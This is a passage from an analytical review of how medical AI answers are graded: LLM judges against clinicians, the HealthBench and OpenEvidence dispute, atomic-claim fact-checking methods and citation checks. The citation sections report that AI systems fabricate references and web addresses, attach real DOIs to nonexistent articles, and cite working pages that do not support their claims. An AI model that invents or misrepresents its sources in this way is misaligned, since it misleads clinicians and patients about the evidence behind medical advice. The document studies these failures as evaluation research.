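Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found much weaker agreement on German hospital documents. They tested six open-weight models (models that a hospital can run on its own computers) on three kinds of grading, then picked a well-performing setup for each and asked what would change if it replaced the experts:

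| Task | Result of replacing the experts |
|---|---|
| Rate a text on a scale | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Choose the better of two texts | 41.7% of winners changed |
| Detect harmful errors | 10.2% of serious errors missed |

The ratings were usually too generous. On summaries of medical reports, the share of items whose accuracy the grader overrated was 64 percentage points higher than the share it underrated. In the paired comparisons, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the grader. All six models also tended to favour machine-written text when the order of the two summaries changed.

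This setup missed serious errors at a rate close to the Mayo grader's, but it raised many false alarms. The worst setup caught only 13% of the errors. Detailed written rules made the ratings less accurate for all six models, though they helped four of them detect more errors, so the Mayo grader's success with explicit rules may not carry over to other tasks. Pakull and colleagues tested no closed frontier models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. The strongest current models might do better.

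The paper also reports that the graders diverged most from experts where the experts were unanimous, using a measure that it acknowledges is stricter on unanimous items. This would be alarming if it held generally, but the average error in rating points was slightly smaller on those items.

Agreement also depends on what the grader has to judge. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, review a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five models and three experts graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, 70% on the extent of possible harm, 68% on missing content and 49% on empathy. The first figure is less impressive because few answers contradicted the consensus, but the models also caught nearly all of 35 answers that the researchers had deliberately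 made false. In a study by Williams and colleagues, cited by Collaco and colleagues, the best model grader matched human graders on only four of 11 criteria.

Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2024 that models grade more like laypeople than like specialists. Pakull and colleagues cite such evidence as their reason for using only specialists' labels, and suggest this pattern may help explain why their graders overrated accuracy.

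### The OpenEvidence dispute

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two AI tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 medical exam questions and 500 HealthBench conversations.

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected to how the HealthBench result was graded in the first version. GPT-4.1 was the only grader and GPT-5 was among the top performers, so OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the leading models. The reviewer argued that this would favour models trained towards similar standards of style and communication. The researchers switched to a majority vote of three models from different companies, but these were the same three models they were comparing.

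The study also had twelve physicians score answers to 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked during routine care. The physicians didn't know which system had written each answer. On a four-point scale, the general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17.

Agreement on individual answers was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20, although most scores were within one point of each other. The averages were still fairly stable because each system received about 300 sets of scores. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

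OpenEvidence rejected the findings. In a reply quoted by Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*, the company argued that general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers. It also said that HealthBench scores responses "largely based on arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices", and gave an example in which OpenEvidence scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header. JMIR reported that the company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked the journal to retract the paper.

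Prior exposure could have inflated the general models' scores on the two public benchmarks, but it can't explain the physicians' ratings, because the NYU questions had never been public. Those questions may still have suited general chatbots, since clinicians had typed them into a GPT model.

The complaint about style is partly right, because a missing email header isn't a medical error even if the user asked for an email. But criteria on communication and following instructions make up only 12% of HealthBench, so "largely" is an exaggeration unless those criteria carry unusually many points. The completeness criteria are a bigger reason not to treat the scores as a measure of accuracy.

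The physicians' ratings also support this. OpenEvidence's lowest marks were for clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers describe its correctness as comparable. The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful content or hallucinations. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, which may have lowered its average. The study is reasonable evidence that physicians preferred the general models' answers, but weak evidence that those answers contained fewer factual errors.

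### Later scores and HealthBench Professional

Physicians' own scores are another reason not to treat HealthBench as a test of accuracy. Physicians writing without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals, probably because they wrote shorter answers that met fewer criteria, not because they got so many medical facts wrong. Physicians who could start from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models alone.

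Models have improved quickly. OpenAI's chart from the time of GPT-5 shows:

| Model | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

The Consensus version, which uses only the 34 shared criteria, has little room left to separate strong models. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 96.5% on it, slightly more than gpt-5-thinking.

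In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench that focuses on clinicians' work. In about a third of its examples, physicians were trying to make models fail, according to the abstract on Wizwand, a website that tracks AI research. The scoring now deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters, which makes it harder to score well by covering everything. Specialists with web access and unlimited time scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals.

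OpenAI has also compared models with physicians using human graders. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above physician-written ones on every criterion, including accuracy. This avoids the biases of a model grader, but the panel could still have overlooked errors in well-written answers.

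## Splitting medical answers into atomic claims

A grader can look for errors that a rubric misses by splitting the whole answer into atomic claims, searching for evidence on each one, and counting how many the evidence supports. Farrow and colleagues checked answers against retrieved evidence and caught some of the planted errors that rubrics had missed. The checks also flagged some of the original answers, but o3 had written those, so some of the flags may have been right.

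### From biographies to medicine

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) set the pattern for this kind of grading, using short biographies written by language models. Grading whole sentences was too coarse, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Instead, a model split each biography into short statements, people corrected the split, and other people checked each statement against Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 statements, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them.

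This cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether each statement is true. For each of the three systems tested, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. Missed errors and false alarms cancel out in an average, so a variant could come this close and still misjudge more than 2% of statements. ChatGPT judged individual statements more accurately than a smaller model paired with a second method. But most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported statements, and its overall scores were less accurate for two of the three systems.

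The method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. Biographies suited the method because they roughly fit these assumptions, but medicine fits all three less well.

Two successors followed in 2024. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to fill in missing context and discard irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that SAFE still extracted opinions, anecdotes and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that can be checked. Three human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. Most of the medical systems of 2025 and 2026 adapt one of these three methods.

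### The six steps

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. It reduces glucose production in the liver and can cause nausea and diarrhoea. Most patients gain weight on it. I hope this helps!" Everything in this answer is right except the weight gain. A claim checker would handle it roughly as follows:

| Step | Result for the metformin answer |
|---|---|
| Extract claims | Nausea and diarrhoea become separate claims |
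| Restore context | "It" becomes "metformin" |
| Select checkable claims | "I hope this helps" drops out |
| Retrieve evidence | One search for each of the five remaining claims |
| Give verdicts | Four claims supported, weight gain unsupported |
| Aggregate | 4 of 5 |

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements for the claims: they should be the right size for the model that checks them, be verifiable, follow from the original sentence, together cover everything checkable in it, and make sense alone. The right size is not settled. Under the annotation guidelines for *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains medical models by reinforcement learning, physicians should split "Metformin is first-line and reduces HbA1c by 1–1.5%" into two claims. (HbA1c measures average blood sugar.) SAFE went much further and split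 one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". When claims overlap, the same fact is counted several times.

On the general-knowledge texts that Magomere and colleagues used, FActScore's splitting method produced an average of 23 claims per text, their own method produced eight, and a third method produced fewer than two. A score that divides by the number of claims therefore depends on the splitting method, so scores based on different methods are not comparable.

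Medical answers are harder to split than biographies. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, tested FActScore's method on answers based on doctors' replies to questions on Reddit. One sentence began "If the tests are rare or uncommon", and the splitter extracted the claim "The tests are rare". The researchers wrote new instructions and examples for medical text, then labelled every claim that each method had extracted from three answers:

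| Method | Claims extracted | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 |

A claim counted as invalid if, for instance, it was unverifiable, incomplete or redundant, or added something that the sentence did not contain. VeriScore's claims were most often valid, but it extracted few of them. It found nothing to check in 15% of the 300 answers, while MedScore found at least one claim in every answer. The validity comparison used only three hand-labelled answers, and the team had written MedScore's instructions to prevent the same faults it was counting. A trade-off between validity and coverage is still plausible, because a strict filter for checkable claims will discard some that matter.

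The choice of evidence matters too. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues dropped Wikipedia from their medical library because searches occasionally returned the plots of medical films and television shows. VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and reads the titles and short snippets of up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims using such evidence. The snippets supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so nearly all its unsupported claims lack sufficient evidence rather than having been shown to be false.

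A true statement about a rare complication could easily end up in that group. Checkers that rely on snippets also did badly on research reports, as a later section describes.

### Two ways to score an answer

FActScore's formula is the share of claims that the source supports:

supported share = S / C

where C is the number of claims and S is the number supported. The metformin answer scores 4/5, or 80%.

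A chatbot could score 100% on this measure by making one safe claim and stopping. SAFE's formula, F1@K, therefore also rewards answers for containing enough supported claims. K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall:

P = S / C

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If no claim is supported, the score is zero. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies the same formula with GPT-5 as the checker, but sets K to the median number of supported claims.

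If K is 8, the metformin answer has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 4/8, or 0.5. Its F1@K is

2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

A longer answer with 16 claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of only 0.5 but a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. The formula therefore ranks an answer with eight unsupported claims above an answer with one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers and that it is debatable whether longer is better. Min and colleagues had found that facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones.

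Any eight supported claims earn full marks for this "recall", however trivial they are, so it doesn't measure whether the answer covered what the patient needed to know. It is also different from a grader's recall of errors, which is the share of errors the grader catches.

### When splitting loses a condition

Consider the advice "In patients with a mechanical heart valve, use warfarin and avoid direct oral anticoagulants." Both drugs prevent blood clots. The advice is correct, because the direct oral drugs protect these patients less well than warfarin does. A careless splitter might produce two claims:

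- Use warfarin.
- Avoid direct oral anticoagulants.

The second claim no longer mentions the heart valve. A checker that searches for evidence on it will find guidelines that recommend direct oral anticoagulants as the first choice for most people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that is a much more common reason to take these drugs. The checker may then mark correct advice as wrong.

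The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a chatbot tells someone with a mechanical valve to take a direct oral anticoagulant instead of warfarin, the same splitter extracts "Direct oral anticoagulants are preferable to warfarin", and the same guidelines support it. A better splitter repeats the condition in both claims: "Warfarin is recommended for patients with a mechanical heart valve" and "Patients with a mechanical heart valve should avoid direct oral anticoagulants." Legal rules also depend on conditions and exceptions, so legal answers raise similar splitting problems (discussed in the section on legal grading).

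Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, propose checking larger units that they call snippets. They started with 276 answers to consumers' health questions and exam-style cases. Physicians had already labelled the 5,755 atomic claims in these answers as true or false. Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing grouped the claims into 2,524 snippets by the following rules:

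| Merge the claims | Keep the claims separate |
|---|---|
| They list features, causes or factors of one subject | A fact can be checked without its neighbours |
| They form a causal or conditional chain | The topic changes |
| They give a conclusion and its premises | They are distinct facts about one subject and don't support a joint conclusion |

The last rule on the right keeps a false claim from going unnoticed among true ones. The heart valve advice would be a single snippet under the rule for conditional chains.

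The annotators judged each snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in the question. The two verdicts differed for 124 snippets, about 5%. In general, 13.6% of snippets were false, compared with 10.5% for the patient, which implies that roughly 100 of the 124 were false as general statements but true for that patient. A checker given only the general statement would wrongly mark these as errors.

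Iqbal and colleagues then asked six models to find the false units without seeing the question or the rest of the answer, and scored them by F1 on false units. GPT-5.4 scored 0.321 on atomic claims and 0.431 on the annotators' snippets, and the other five models also did better on snippets. GPT-5.4 scored almost as well, 0.429, on snippets it had formed itself by extracting claims and then grouping them. But four of the other five models did worse on these machine-made snippets than on atomic claims, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from 0.316 to 0.235. Longer units seem to help only if the checker can reason about several linked statements at once.

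Part of GPT-5.4's gain may be an artefact of the measure. One false claim usually makes a whole snippet false, so the share of false units is probably larger among snippets than among claims, and F1 on false units tends to rise with that share. The team avoided this problem in a test on MedHallu, a set of true and false medical answers, by giving one verdict per answer. GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.694 to 0.720 on that test, but the answers are typically a single sentence, so splitting them can do little harm. The team's best evidence for grouping comes from another test, in which it rewrote atomic claims to stand alone but did not merge them. This produced only about a quarter of the gain seen with merged snippets.

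Snippets do not necessarily save money either. The annotators' grouping cut the number of units to check by 56%, but forming snippets automatically takes an extra model call for every answer. The whole process cost 19% more than checking atomic claims when GPT-5.4 did the splitting and grouping, and 34% less when a small open model did.

Magomere and colleagues keep the claims small but have the model identify links such as cause, comparison and negation before it splits each sentence. After further training, their method reached an average F1 of about 72% on general-knowledge texts, compared with about 66% for FActScore's splitting.

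### One tenfold dose among 20 claims

Even perfect splitting and checking can produce a misleading score. An answer about methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis might contain 20 claims, of which 19 are correct and one gives the weekly dose as 150 mg instead of 15 mg. The share of supported claims would be 95%, the same as if the only mistake were the year doctors first used the drug.

F1@K does not distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong year. If K is 15, recall is 1 and the score rises to 97% in either case. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, penalize contradictions by multiplying the supported share of claims by one minus the contradicted share. This gives 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, but the deduction is still the same for both errors.

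Another option is to fail the whole answer if any claim fails, as Iqbal and colleagues did with MedHallu. This catches the wrong dose, but it also means that a single mistake by the checker can fail a correct answer. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, independently for each claim. An answer with 20 correct claims then has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of passing, so the checker would fail nearly two-thirds of such answers.

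Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, weight each claim by the harm it could do. They work on veterinary questions, and a model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm), on the assumption that the claim is wrong and a vet acts on it. A claim's weight is its rating raised to the power 2.426:

| Harm rating | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 |
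| 3 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 28.9 |
| 5 | 49.6 |

The exponent looks oddly precise, but it has a simple purpose. If an answer has equally many claims at each level, those rated 5 carry half the total weight. The score is

weight of supported claims / weight of all claims

If the wrong methotrexate dose is rated 5 and the other 19 claims are rated 2, the answer scores 102/152, or 67%. If the other claims are rated 3, the answer scores 85%. The weighting makes the error more visible, but other important claims can still dilute it. Kartáč and colleagues also report an absolute version, which adds up the weights of the unsupported claims. The dose adds 49.6 to that total no matter how many correct claims the answer contains.

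The rating depends on what could go wrong rather than what did, so a dose that is off by 5% and one that is off by a factor of ten could both be rated 5.

The researchers tested the system on six models' answers to 67 questions based on real queries from vets. They sampled passages from the answers and split them into 4,986 claims. Three veterinary experts (practitioners, students or recent graduates) rated each claim. The experts agreed moderately on whether the cited excerpts supported a claim (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623) and less on how harmful the claim could be (0.462). The weights therefore rest on judgments that experts often disagree about.

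The researchers also checked the splitting by hand. They found problems in 11 of 120 passages, or 9%:

- five changed the meaning slightly
- three left a passage only partly split
- two left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved
- one produced an uninformative claim

They found no invented or missing claims. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 120 passages, the average change was about 0.006. This result is much better than FActScore's 14 valid claims out of 75, but the texts and standards differ, and this splitter was a newer model that could see the preceding text.

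The benefit of harm weighting is less clear. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the checker, the correlation between the absolute score and the score calculated from the experts' ratings was 0.74 with harm weights and 0.67 without them. For the version that runs from 0 to 1, removing the weights slightly raised the correlation. The experts never rated a passage overall, so the study can't show whether vets would find the weighted score more useful than a plain percentage. The checker also sees only the excerpts that the answer cites, so it measures citation support, which the next section covers.

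### Do smaller units help clinicians agree?

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared coarse and fine grading. Six physicians rated answers to 100 real patient questions for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The physicians rated answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences sampled per answer, and the researchers randomized the order of the questions. The smallest unit graded was a sentence, which can contain several atomic claims.

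| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

The second column has two agreement figures because the researchers measured agreement in two ways. One compares ratings of individual sentences on a three-point scale. The other combines those ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer, which counts as incorrect if any sentence is incorrect.

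This is weaker evidence for using smaller units to judge accuracy than it first appears. The agreement measure, Randolph's kappa, assumes that physicians giving yes-or-no verdicts would agree 50% of the time by chance, however lopsided the verdicts are. Here about 97% of the verdicts were "correct", if we read the average ratings as shares of correct answers. A kappa of 0.88 means that the physicians agreed 94% of the time, about as often as they would if they had marked answers "correct" at random 97% of the time. The kappa is therefore weak evidence that they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The study also had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the physicians caught more mistakes by reading sentence by sentence.

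The study has firmer evidence that grading smaller units reduces one bias. The human physicians' answers were shorter than the models', and raters gave them 0.78 for correctness when judging whole answers but 0.99 when judging sentences. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. Raters who see a whole answer may be mistaking brevity for inaccuracy. Rating three sentences instead of six cut the time to roughly that of whole-answer grading, with similar results. This is reasonable for comparing systems, but a sample of three sentences could easily miss an error such as a wrong dose.

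Experts can still disagree about a lot after an answer is split into atomic claims. In June 2026, Jung and colleagues released a benchmark based on Cochrane reviews, which assess all the relevant studies on a medical question and are among the most trusted sources in medicine. An AI system researches the question and writes a conclusion, and a model splits both that conclusion and the review's into atomic facts. Two doctors checked 469 of these facts and found 96% faithful to the sentences they came from.

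The benchmark measures precision by comparing the AI system's facts with the review, and recall by checking how many of the authors' facts the system's conclusion covers. Two doctors labelled samples of both sets of facts, and a third settled their disagreements. Each fact took six minutes on average, even though the doctors had the review in front of them. At that rate, one pass through the 248 sampled facts takes about 25 hours.

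| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with doctor | 0.519 | 0.658 |
| Model grader with doctors, average | 0.512 | 0.695 |

The doctors gave the same precision label to only 69% of facts, even though they had just three labels to choose from ("supported", "contradicted" and "not supported") and were comparing short, self-contained statements with a review they were told to treat as correct. Grading therefore still takes judgment after an answer is split. The study didn't have doctors grade whole answers, so it doesn't show whether they would have agreed less without the splitting. Its kappas can't be compared with the much higher ones of Bologna and colleagues, because one study used Cohen's kappa and the other used Randolph's.

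The model grader, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 against the final labels was 0.837 for precision and 0.868 for recall. These scores are probably a little high, because the team tried several models, prompts and settings on the same facts and kept the best. Only 19 of the facts in the precision sample contradicted the review, which is too few to show much about how well the grader spots contradictions.

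The study's most alarming result is that 45% to 84% of the AI systems' conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that the grader marked as contradicting the review. Because each conclusion contains many facts, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate this figure. The overall scores were also low. With the Cochrane reviews themselves blocked, the best system in the main test reached an F1 of 0.337, and a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later reached 0.411. But a low score doesn't mean that most of the conclusion is false, because a true fact counts against precision if the review doesn't mention it.

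### Errors that no single claim contains

Some faults, most simply omissions, leave every claim in an answer true. Min and colleagues give the example of a model's biography of Mary I of England, which includes her exclusion from the line of succession after her father's annulment and her half-brother becoming king, but omits how she returned to the succession and became queen. It scores high because its claims are true. In medicine, an answer might correctly describe how to take methotrexate but leave out the blood tests. Farrow and colleagues planted 13 kinds of medical error, including two of this type, leaving out a critical step and failing to ask for information that the chatbot needs.

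Finding omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built one by extracting 5,133 claims from 50 chapters on tumours in the World Health Organization's classification, then measured how many an AI-written guideline also contained. Jung and colleagues' recall works the same way. Both methods need a good expert text on exactly the same question, which rarely exists for a patient's question to a chatbot. They also count every missing claim equally, so omitting a warning lowers the score no more than omitting a detail about a tumour's appearance.

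Experts also find omissions hard to judge. Bologna and colleagues found that agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was only 0.24 for whole answers and 0.43 or 0.27 for sentences. This may be because raters have to imagine what the answer should have contained.

A bad inference can also connect two true claims. A chatbot might write, "Your father had a heart attack at 80, so you need a statin." The father may have had the heart attack, and the patient may need a statin because of very high cholesterol. The error is in the word "so", because a parent's heart attack at 80 is weak evidence about their child's risk. If a splitter produces one claim about the father and one about the statin, neither contains the error. Song and colleagues found the same difficulty in ordinary text, such as the claim that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist.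 Evidence that he won and that he had the reputation does not establish that the win strengthened it.

MedSNIP's rules keep such claims together. Among the merged snippets, the largest gain was on causal and conditional chains, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.304 to 0.387. That is still low, so a model can still fail to detect a wrong inference even when it is kept intact.

An answer can make only true claims, omit nothing important, and still mislead through misplaced emphasis. For example, an answer about a new, severe headache might spend five sentences on tension and dehydration, then mention in a final clause that a sudden, explosive onset can mean bleeding in the brain. A worried reader could conclude that rest and water are enough. Harm weights won't lower this answer's score, because they only penalize claims that fail the check. A person who reads the whole answer might object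 immediately, which is a good reason to keep some whole-answer grading alongside the claim checks.

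## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

Many chatbots and research agents cite sources for their statements, so a grader can compare each claim with the cited passage. This mostly takes careful reading. A layperson who doesn't know whether two drugs interact can usually tell whether a page of a guideline mentions the interaction. The citation also points the grader to the evidence, which most of the claim checkers in the last section had to find themselves.

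A claim can pass this check and still be false. Suppose a chatbot tells adults with rheumatoid arthritis how often to take methotrexate and cites a web page:

| Claim | Cited page | Exists? | On topic? | Supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | Address that leads nowhere | No | – | – | No |
| Once a day | Leaflet on methotrexate's side effects | Yes | Yes | No | No |
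| Once a day | Blog post recommending daily doses for arthritis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Once a week | Leaflet on methotrexate's side effects | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Software can usually tell whether a page exists, and a careful layperson or a model grader can usually judge whether it is on topic and supports the claim. Deciding whether a medical claim is true takes medical knowledge. A blog post can fully support a dangerous claim, and a correct dose can fail the support check because a chatbot cited the wrong leaflet. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) also ask whether a source is adequate for the reader's situation. For example, a guideline for adults may fully support a dose that would harm a child.

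Even checking whether a source supports a claim sometimes takes an expert. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), two specialists read AI-written syntheses of 102 papers on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. One synthesis abbreviated "capping inversion", a warm layer of air that holds storms back, as CIN. Meteorologists use CIN to mean convective inhibition, but a layperson comparing the synthesis with the papers could easily miss the error.

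### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarize how well an answer's citations support it. For citation recall, as *MedCite* (2025) defines it for medical answers, the grader reads all the sources cited for a statement together and decides whether they support everything in it. Citation precision looks at each citation separately and asks whether it supports the statement it is attached to. In their simplest form:

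citation recall = fully supported statements / statements that need a source

citation precision = supporting citations / all citations

Suppose a report has 20 statements that need a source, and its citations fully support 12 of them. Of its 25 citations, 20 support their statements. Recall is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 20/25, or 80%. The F1 score, which combines them, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.69.

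In this section, precision and recall describe the answer's citations, while in earlier sections they described how well a grader finds errors. An uncited statement lowers citation recall but leaves precision unchanged, so a system can score well on precision by providing citations only for its safest statements.

Leaving uncited claims out of the score can make a system look much better. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation from a guideline. When GPT-4.1 mini supplied a genuine quotation, the quotation fully supported the claim 36% of the time. But the model gave no genuine quotation for most of its claims, so only 13% of all its claims were fully supported.

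### Fabricated references

The simplest failure is a source that doesn't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had probably gone offline, and if not, they counted the address as fabricated.

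By this test, 3% to 13% of the addresses were fabricated, depending on the system, and 5% to 18% failed for either reason. Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but the rates could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as fabricated if it later went offline.

Two research agents together fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight simpler systems that search the web once. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses and fabricated 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, less than the average for the simpler systems, so the combined rate doesn't show that research agents in general are worse.

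A second test used somewhat newer models and questions from 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave these three models a tool for testing their own links, and the share of links in their final answers that were confirmed dead fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. Most of these pages were probably real, since 89% of the 600 that the researchers tried in a full browser were live or merely blocked.

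A fabricated reference can have a working link. In a search that Al Kalbani and colleagues excluded from their scores, Google's NotebookLM listed a nonexistent article with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) that belongs to an unrelated paper. A program that only tests whether links open would miss this, so the checker also has to compare the title and authors with those of the linked paper.

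### Working links that don't support the claim

SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, uses a model grader to check whether the web sources a model cites for a medical answer support the statements attached to them. As Al Kalbani and colleagues summarize the results, 50–90% of the answers from seven models lacked full support from their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The failure rate is higher for whole answers because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer.

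Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited research reports from 14 models. Software paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. A model grader then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates. The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did much better on the first two checks than on the third:

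| Check | Range across 11 models |
|---|---|
| The link works | 94–100% |
| The page is on topic | 81–96% |
| The page supports the claim | 39–77% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would probably trust the report too much.

Onweller and colleagues call the third check "Fact Check" and its result "factual accuracy", but the grader compared each claim only with the cited page. It also failed claims when the page didn't mention the fact or the verdict was uncertain. The 39–77% is therefore not the share of claims that were true.

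The rules for pairing sentences with citations matter too. Under one rule, a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, whereas Zhang and colleagues apply a citation only to the nearest claim. The broader rule leaves fewer claims uncited, but it checks cited pages against sentences the model may have based on something else.

The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two models could make:

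| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The paper's headline drop of about 42% is the average of the two falls in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6). Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so those checks would not have revealed the problem.

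Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts from different sources as the number of sources grows. This is plausible, but the scoring may exaggerate the effect. The grader judged each citation separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both, even if the pages together supported all of it. Reports based on more searches probably contain more such sentences. MedCite's version of recall avoids this problem because the grader reads the sources together.

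### One claim with two possible verdicts

Zhang and colleagues wanted to spare clinicians from hunting through long documents, which is why they asked for quotations. They used 222 artificial questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and gave every model the same relevant sections to read. One answer concerned aspirin for preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure:

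| | |
|---|---|
| Guideline, as quoted in the answer | Tell patients how they can benefit from "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" |
| Claude Opus 5's claim | Counsel her about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk |
| Lenient verdict | Pass, because the drug, dose and purpose match |
| Strict verdict | Fail, because the quotation doesn't mention 12 weeks |

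Doctors do commonly start aspirin at around 12 weeks, so the claim fails the strict check without being wrong. The choice of verdict has a large effect on the results:

| Share of all claims | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a genuine quotation | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Quotation supports at least part of the claim | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Quotation supports the whole claim | 75.6% | 37.1% |

Claude Opus 5 wrote longer claims, which are harder to support in full, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on claims of similar length. Most failures across the 14 models involved an extra detail, as in the aspirin example. In others, the models made a recommendation stronger or applied it to too many patients. Only two of about 7,000 claims with quotations contradicted the quoted text.

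When a model grader searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So in most of the failures, the model had read text that supported the claim but quoted too little of it.

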